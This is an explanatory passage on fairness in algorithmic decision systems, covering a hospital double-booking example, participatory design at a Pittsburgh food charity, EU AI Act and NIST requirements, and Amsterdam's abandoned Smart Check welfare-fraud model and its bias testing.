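### When the figures and the patients disagree

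According to the hospital's figures, the retrained system now favours patients who need an interpreter. They arrive to find their slot shared at only 6 per cent of their appointments, compared with almost 10 per cent for other patients. The hospital presents these figures to a panel of patients, and those who need interpreters still object.

The hospital books an interpreter for half an hour. When two patients share a slot and the doctor sees the other patient first, the interpreter may have to leave before the consultation. Staff find that four of the 12 patients who needed an interpreter and arrived for a shared slot went home without a consultation, although the records list all 12 as having attended. The other 78 patients in shared slots waited longer, but all of them saw a doctor.

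The hospital can settle part of this disagreement by counting consultations instead of arrivals. But double-booking the 20 interpreter appointments still fills eight empty slots, while four people lose their consultations, for a net gain of four. A manager who wants as many consultations as possible will keep double-booking. The patients reply that nobody who arrives on time should lose an appointment so that someone else can have an earlier one.

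Collecting more data will not resolve this disagreement. The patients have the better case here, because the gain is small, the loss falls on people who did what the hospital asked, and there are other ways to fill the slots. If the hospital gained 40 consultations for every four it lost, the choice would be much harder.

Patients can also be wrong about the facts. They might blame double-booking for long waits on Tuesdays when the records show that the Tuesday doctor always runs late. The hospital should investigate an objection before accepting or dismissing it.

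Under the *Playbook*, the steward would probably make the final decision, because the steward is accountable for bias and the committee only advises. This makes it clear who is to blame, but an executive in that role who wants more consultations could listen to the committee and then overrule it.

### A framework for comparing values

Privacy was at stake in the hospital as well as fairness, because staff had to ask patients why they stayed away and some of the answers would have been private. Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues (2022) argue in *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems* that audits concentrate on bias and neglect values that are harder to measure, such as people's ability to contest a decision.

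One framework arranges values in a circle, an idea taken from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. Neighbouring values share a motivation, and opposite ones tend to conflict. Privacy, security and performance are opposite transparency and explainability. Explaining a decision, for example, can reveal personal data. Fairness and the public interest are opposite the values that give individuals power over decisions about them.

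A team using the framework works through five steps:

1. Choose the values that matter for the project.
2. Break each value into criteria, such as a patient's right to correct her data.
3. Decide what would show that the system meets each criterion. This could be a number, a practice such as a complaints procedure, or a document such as a consent form.
4. Identify the stakeholders who should discuss the conflicts.
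5. Choose a way of presenting the information that suits each of them.

Yurrita and colleagues illustrate these steps with an imaginary system that accepts or refuses applications for life insurance. Its developers know that it should be fair and allow some human control, but they don't know whether they have overlooked other values or how to explain their choices to applicants.

The framework would help the appointment team notice that its phone survey needs patients' consent. The circle is less useful for finding the team's main conflict, since privacy and fairness are on different axes and not opposite each other. Teams should therefore treat the circle as a list of likely conflicts and look for others themselves.

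The framework also lists fairness measures, such as error rates, without saying how large a difference is acceptable. The fairness measures that Yurrita and colleagues list cover a system's outputs but not their effects on people, so they would have missed the patients who lost their interpreters. An operator can use the framework to organise a discussion and still ignore the result, unless it has agreed in advance to be bound by it.

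### Stakeholders who vote through models

412 Food Rescue, a food charity in Pittsburgh, gave stakeholders a more direct role. It collects surplus food from shops and other donors, which volunteers drive to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Staff dispatchers choose who gets each donation, sometimes more than 100 times a day. They often chose whatever was convenient, and 20 per cent of the recipient organisations received 70 per cent of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm that would reduce the dispatchers' workload and share food more fairly, but it was unsure how to weigh recipients' needs against the distance volunteers had to drive.

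For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) spent a year designing the algorithm with three of the charity's staff, eight recipient organisations, six donors and six volunteers (counting one couple as a single participant). All the participants had chosen to join the study, and all but one were white. The people who eat the food did not take part because, according to the paper, they generally knew nothing about how the deliveries worked and the charity had no contact details for them. Staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them instead, a practical choice that left out those with the most to lose.

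Each participant first compared 40 to 50 pairs of possible recipients, which differed on eight factors such as travel time, local poverty and the date of the last donation. The researchers used these choices to fit a simple model of each participant's priorities. It gives a recipient with characteristics x the score β · x, where β lists the weights the participant seems to put on each factor. Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rule. When they then chose which represented them better, ten picked the fitted model and five picked their own rule.

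Asking people to choose between pairs of options and asking them to write a rule could produce different priorities. One staff member favoured short journeys when choosing between pairs, because she pictured real deliveries, but her written rule favoured poorer areas. She decided that her choices were closer to what mattered in practice. The director of a shelter chose his written rule, because he thought policy should rest on principles and not on case-by-case reactions. He did so even though the rule predicted only 76 per cent of his later choices, while a model fitted to his pairwise choices predicted 90 per cent. An organisation that used only one method could easily mistake the method's effects for people's settled views.

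When a donation arrives, each person's model ranks the possible recipients. The system combines the rankings by Borda count, in which a first place among m options earns m − 1 points, a second place m − 2, and so on down to zero. Ordinary preference learning follows the same voting rule without anyone having chosen it. Participants thought some groups should count for more, and on average gave 46 per cent of the votes to the charity's staff, 24 per cent to recipient organisations, 19 per cent to volunteers and 11 per cent to donors.

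Suppose there are three possible recipients and everyone within a group agrees:

| Group | Votes | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | Shelter | After-school club | Food pantry |
| Recipient organisations | 24 | Food pantry | After-school club | Shelter |
| Volunteers | 19 | Food pantry | After-school club | Shelter |
| Donors | 11 | After-school club | Food pantry | Shelter |

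The club gets 46 + 24 + 19 + (2 × 11) = 111 points, the pantry 97 and the shelter 92. The club wins even though only the donors put it first. Similarly, the system's top twelve recommendations in the study often included no group's first choice. Several participants asked to see those first choices as well.

The weights also concentrate influence among staff. Three staff members share 46 votes and eight recipient organisations share 24, so one staff member counts for about as much as five recipient organisations. Participants gave staff more weight because staff know the whole operation, but this gives the operator almost half the vote on how to change its own practices.

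Lee and colleagues tested the finished algorithm on 1,760 donations from 2018 and compared its choices with those dispatchers had made and with random selection. The Gini index in the table measures inequality, from 0 if every organisation gets the same number of donations to 100 if one organisation gets them all.

| | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half of organisations that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
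| Median poverty rate in the area served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median household income in the area served | $42,255 | $40,275 |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

Random selection produced a Gini index of 32, so the algorithm achieved most of the possible reduction in inequality. It also sent food to somewhat poorer areas without lengthening journeys.

These results come from a simulation that accounted for opening hours and the kinds of food each organisation accepts, but not for everything a dispatcher has to deal with, such as a pantry with a full fridge. More importantly, the researchers did not compare the algorithm with one that the charity or a programmer had designed alone. Any rule that considered need, distance and past donations might have done better than tired dispatchers who tended to remember the same few organisations. The test is therefore good evidence for the algorithm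 but weak evidence that participation made it better.

The interviews provide better evidence of what participation added. Staff had assumed that volunteers cared mainly about short journeys, but several volunteers gave equal weight to recipients' needs. One staff member realised she had probably been hearing only from people who complained. Staff also found that they disagreed about whether to favour larger organisations. All the participants said that involving several groups increased their trust in the algorithm and the charity, although people who agree to join a year-long project may be unusually well disposed. One volunteer, however, came to trust the charity less when she saw how little weight its staff gave to poverty.

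The method combines people's views, but it does not determine who takes part or which factors they can consider. The researchers chose the eight factors from earlier interviews and left out those without reliable data. A dispatcher also makes the final decision on every donation and can reject all the recommendations. Nearly all the participants wanted this, because a person might have information the algorithm lacks. But a dispatcher could also use this power to return to the familiar organisations, so the charity would need to check how often that happened.

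In all three designs, affected people have a say only if an operator or a research team invites them. Katzman, Green and Dillahunt (2026), in *Designing for Proactive Accountability*, criticise technology governance for often being top-down and reactive, which leaves marginalised communities with little power to deal with harms before they occur.

### What law and standards ask for

The EU's AI Act contains versions of both methods but assigns them to different organisations. Article 10 applies to providers, which develop high-risk systems. The *Digital Omnibus on AI*, which amended the Act in July 2026, describes their duty as detecting, preventing and correcting biases that are likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Article 10 also requires providers to address their assumptions about what their data are supposed to measure. A regulator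 could use this requirement to question a label, though the Act does not prescribe a test like the *Playbook*'s.

Article 27 requires some deployers, the Act's term for organisations that use a system, to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. These deployers include public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of certain credit and insurance systems. According to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, which reproduces the amended text, the assessment must describe how and how often the deployer will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect, the specific risks to those groups, who will oversee it, and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. Deployers still do not have to consult the affected groups.

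Neither duty applies yet. The amending regulation postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national enforcement arrangements were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Only one of the supporting standards, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

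The European Union's new Article 4a, already in force, allows organisations to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias when this is strictly necessary and other data would not work. They must protect the data and delete them afterwards. Beyond providers of high-risk systems, the permission now also covers deployers and other kinds of AI, but for these organisations it "does not create any obligation" to look for bias.

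It is unclear whether the appointment system would count as high-risk. Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential services, including healthcare, and double-booking a patient is not obviously a decision about eligibility. If the system is not high-risk, the hospital is allowed to use data on ethnicity to test it but does not have to test it.

If the system is high-risk, dividing the work between the hospital and the company that sold it could still cause problems. The company can change the label, but the hospital is better placed to learn about the interpreters. Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires the hospital to send its assessment to a regulator, not to the company. The Act separately requires deployers to monitor their systems and tell the provider about serious risks, so the information might eventually reach the company. A hospital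 could make this more reliable by agreeing in the contract to share its findings with the company.

In 2022, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published guidance on bias as Special Publication 1270. NIST recommends a "socio-technical" approach, which means studying a system together with the people and institutions around it. It distinguishes systemic, human, and statistical and computational bias, and warns that most efforts concentrate on the statistical kind. In the appointment example, the English-only phone line would be systemic bias, a receptionist's belief that people who miss appointments don't care would be human bias, and the faulty label would be statistical bias. The guidance is voluntary, so American hospitals have to follow it only if a law or contract requires them to.

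## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam spent several years building Smart Check, a model to help decide which welfare applications its fraud investigators should look into. The city tested the model for bias, adjusted it, consulted a council that included people on benefits, and tried it on real applicants in 2023. Few organisations have used statistical tests and consultation so thoroughly on one system, but the city abandoned Smart Check after the trial.

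Most of the evidence comes from a 2025 investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Privacy law barred the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists wrote tests that officials ran on the real data, and the officials sent back the totals. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results, so small differences in the figures deserve caution.

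### What the model was meant to do

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and passes suspicious ones to an investigator. Investigators can demand bank records, summon applicants to city hall and sometimes visit their homes unannounced, all of which may delay payments. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

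Amsterdam wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening so that the city would investigate fewer people but find problems in a larger share of cases. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as keeping vulnerable people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to repay the excess. Officials projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save the city €2.4 million a year.

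The model was trained to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy", which could mean an honest mistake as well as fraud. The labels came from 3,400 past investigations, and the city admitted that they were open to subjective interpretation, so they may have been biased. The records also covered only people whom staff had already chosen to investigate. More than half of the records carried that label, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7 per cent of people.

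The model had 15 inputs, including previous benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The team left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. It chose an "explainable boosting machine", from the same family of readable models that Caruana and colleagues fitted to the pneumonia data. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the investigators.

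Welfare recipients and their advocates had other priorities. They wanted benefits to keep up with the cost of living, fewer demands to document every change in their lives, and less distrust from officials. They would presumably have welcomed fewer needless investigations too, so the two sides' goals overlapped. But even a perfect version of Smart Check would not have addressed most of their requests.

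### The Participation Council's objections

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project, but the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives, did not. City staff first presented the plan to the council in late 2021.

After two more meetings, the council advised the city in March 2022 to stop. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024), the city's own account of the consultation, lists three concerns. The council thought it discriminatory to treat inputs such as year of birth as signs of fraud. It objected to using algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control. It also considered processing so much personal data disproportionate to the small number of irregularities, as only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

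The team removed age and some other inputs and took more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly. It then continued the project, and the council stopped taking part. The council's main objection was to building the model at all, but it influenced only how the model worked. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the whole council would ever have supported the model and thought its members were too afraid of another scandal.

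People had reason to fear a welfare-fraud model. The Dutch government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the affair in 2021.

Elected politicians had even less say than the Participation Council. Members of the city council learned about Smart Check only in March 2023, the month the team had planned to start the pilot.

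### Bias in the first version

The team presented a bias analysis to the Participation Council in late 2021. In May 2022 it tested the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications that the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch nationality were about 30 per cent more likely than Dutch nationals to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14 per cent more likely than women to be wrongly flagged. These disparities occurred even though the model's inputs excluded nationality and gender.

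The same month, the city published a guide to bias in its models, the City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), so the team was not short of advice. The harder problem was deciding which gap to close. Lighthouse's figures for the original model show how much depends on the measure:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
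| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of those not worth investigating who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, but flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong. The figures imply that 60 per cent of the non-Dutch applications and 47 per cent of the Dutch ones counted as worth investigating. With such different base rates, an imperfect model could not produce equal results for both groups on every measure.

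The city chose the second measure, the share of people in each group who were wrongly flagged. It reasoned that a needless investigation harms the person investigated, so each group should bear an equal share of that burden. It rejected the share of flags that were wrong because it thought that measure focused too much on the model's efficiency. The chosen measure was also practical because the city could calculate it without investigating anyone the model had not flagged.

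However, this measure gives weak protection to honest applicants in a group with a high base rate. If the city had equalised the figures in the table by reducing the non-Dutch one to 13.7 per cent, a non-Dutch applicant with nothing wrong would still have had a 34 per cent chance of being flagged, compared with 26 per cent for a Dutch one. This is because a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants had nothing wrong.

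The team also measured bias among its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers tended to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the opposite of the model's pattern.

### Reweighting the records

To correct the model, the team reweighted the past investigations. Among investigation-worthy cases, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among the other cases, it did the reverse. This brought the two groups' rates of investigation-worthy cases closer together in the training data, which weakened the link the model could learn between signs of a migration background and risk.

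The team could not tell how much of the original difference came from biased investigations, because the records covered only people whom staff had already chosen to investigate.

On the May 2022 test data, the repaired model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants at almost the same rate. In the city's internal tests, the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap between the two groups in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially. Full-time parents had already been more likely than other people to be wrongly flagged, and that gap widened too. The city had not checked for it, and the journalists found it later.

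Lighthouse calls this kind of trade-off mathematically guaranteed, which is a slight overstatement, because a more accurate model can narrow several gaps in error rates at once. Reweighting gave the model no new information about who had made a mistake, so it mostly shifted errors from some people to others.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned officials that adjusting the model for nationality might still leave it biased against combined groups, such as migrant women, and that this bias would be hard to detect.

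### The live pilot

The pilot ran for a few months in the spring and summer of 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. This time the flags could lead to investigations, although the model could not reject anyone. According to *Researchworthiness*, Smart Check's entry in the city's public Algorithm Register, one employee checked whether each flagged application needed investigating, another investigated it, and a third made the final decision. Staff could also refer applications the model had not flagged.

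The bias returned in the opposite direction, with women now 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The model also sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had, although it was meant to send fewer, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right.

The model flagged too many applicants because half the cases in its training records were problems, which led it to overestimate the risk among ordinary applicants. As a rough illustration, suppose 7 per cent of ordinary applications need investigating. A score of 0.56 would then correspond to a real chance of only about 9 per cent. Lighthouse points out that the city could have solved this by raising the threshold.

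Nobody has established why the bias changed direction. The reweighting may have overcorrected, the people who applied in 2023 may have differed from those in the old records, or the change may have been due to chance. For example, if the model had wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women in the pilot, a gap at least that large would arise about 15 per cent of the time even if the model treated both sexes alike. The groups that did worse were also the ones caseworkers had tended to flag wrongly. City staff decided whether each flag was right, so the results may partly reflect their judgement.

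How the model compared with caseworkers is also uncertain. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's final evaluation found that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* concludes that the model was biased and no more effective than caseworkers. The journalists' account deserves more weight because they published the counts behind it.

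However, the pilot was poorly designed for this comparison. According to the Pulitzer Center's account, a human reviewed the same applications as the model. According to Lighthouse's methodology, the model fully replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. Both could be true if staff reviewed applications after seeing the model's result. The city could have compared the two fairly by randomly assigning applications to the model or to caseworkers, much as Grimon and Mills did with reports of child maltreatment.

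In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. De Koning's team could not rule out that the model discriminated, and Groot Wassink later told the council that he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The team had wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. The city council agreed to end the project in April 2024. By then it had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

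### After the model

The city went back to relying on caseworkers, whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by 2025. In a 2024 letter to the council, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, Groot Wassink described a more useful step, a planned pilot that would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion. Random checks show how common mistakes are in each group regardless of whom staff suspect, which the records used to train Smart Check could not show.

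The letter also commits the city to treating a welfare application as a request for help, after years of focusing on whether applicants were entitled to the money. This is closer to what recipients had asked for. The city does not appear to have published results from the random checks yet or to have revived Smart Check. The model's register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists it as out of use but still includes the pre-pilot claims that it treats groups more equally and works better than staff.

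In June 2026 Amnesty International called for a ban on governments' use of risk-profiling algorithms and an immediate halt until the ban is in place (van Trigt, 2026, *Amnesty International*). Bias in welfare enforcement also occurs outside cities that experiment with models. *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that, according to an internal analysis, the fraud unit of UWV, the national benefits agency, fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly. The minister has asked for an investigation. Amsterdam's caseworkers seemed to have the opposite bias, so a public body cannot assume that it knows which groups its staff treat worse.

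### Competing lessons

Some of those involved see the project as evidence that safeguards work. The city set conditions in advance, opened its code to journalists, measured the results and stopped after about 1,600 applications because the results were bad. The childcare benefits scandal, by contrast, lasted six years. But several safeguards had failed to stop the model. Deloitte and the data protection officer approved it, and it passed the bias test that cleared it for use on real people. Some applicants then faced needless scrutiny during the pilot. People were finally protected because the city kept measuring after launch and an alderman was willing to end the project when its managers wanted to continue.

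The facts most clearly support the conclusion that a statistical repair can succeed on old data and fail in live use. They do not show that every such repair will fail. A later version might have done better with a threshold suited to ordinary applicants, labels from random checks and a longer trial without consequences for applicants.

De Zwart thinks the city should never have started the project. He told the journalists that it had used every tool of responsible AI on "something that is fundamentally a bad idea", and suggested building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but do not apply. The Participation Council had also called for an end to the project, before the May 2022 test found bias against migrants and men. Its complaint that the data processing was disproportionate would have applied even to an unbiased model.

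Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, replies that going back to caseworkers is also a choice, and that many of de Zwart's criticisms apply to caseworkers too. This is a good argument against treating the old process as neutral. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agreed that the old process discriminated and said the council had always thought so. But Berkers's argument does not show that the city needed a model, because the city could have changed the process in other ways.

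The objective is hardest to defend if the city's goal was, as it said, to prevent debt, because predicting which applications deserve investigation is an indirect way to do that. Jansen (2026), in *Hoe gemeenten inwoners opzadelen met onnodige bijstandsschulden*, reports that Dutch municipalities themselves often push low-income residents into debt, and that more leniency and a better application process make large repayments less likely. The city could have compared these options with Smart Check in 2021, when the Participation Council first raised its doubts and before the city had spent most of the money.
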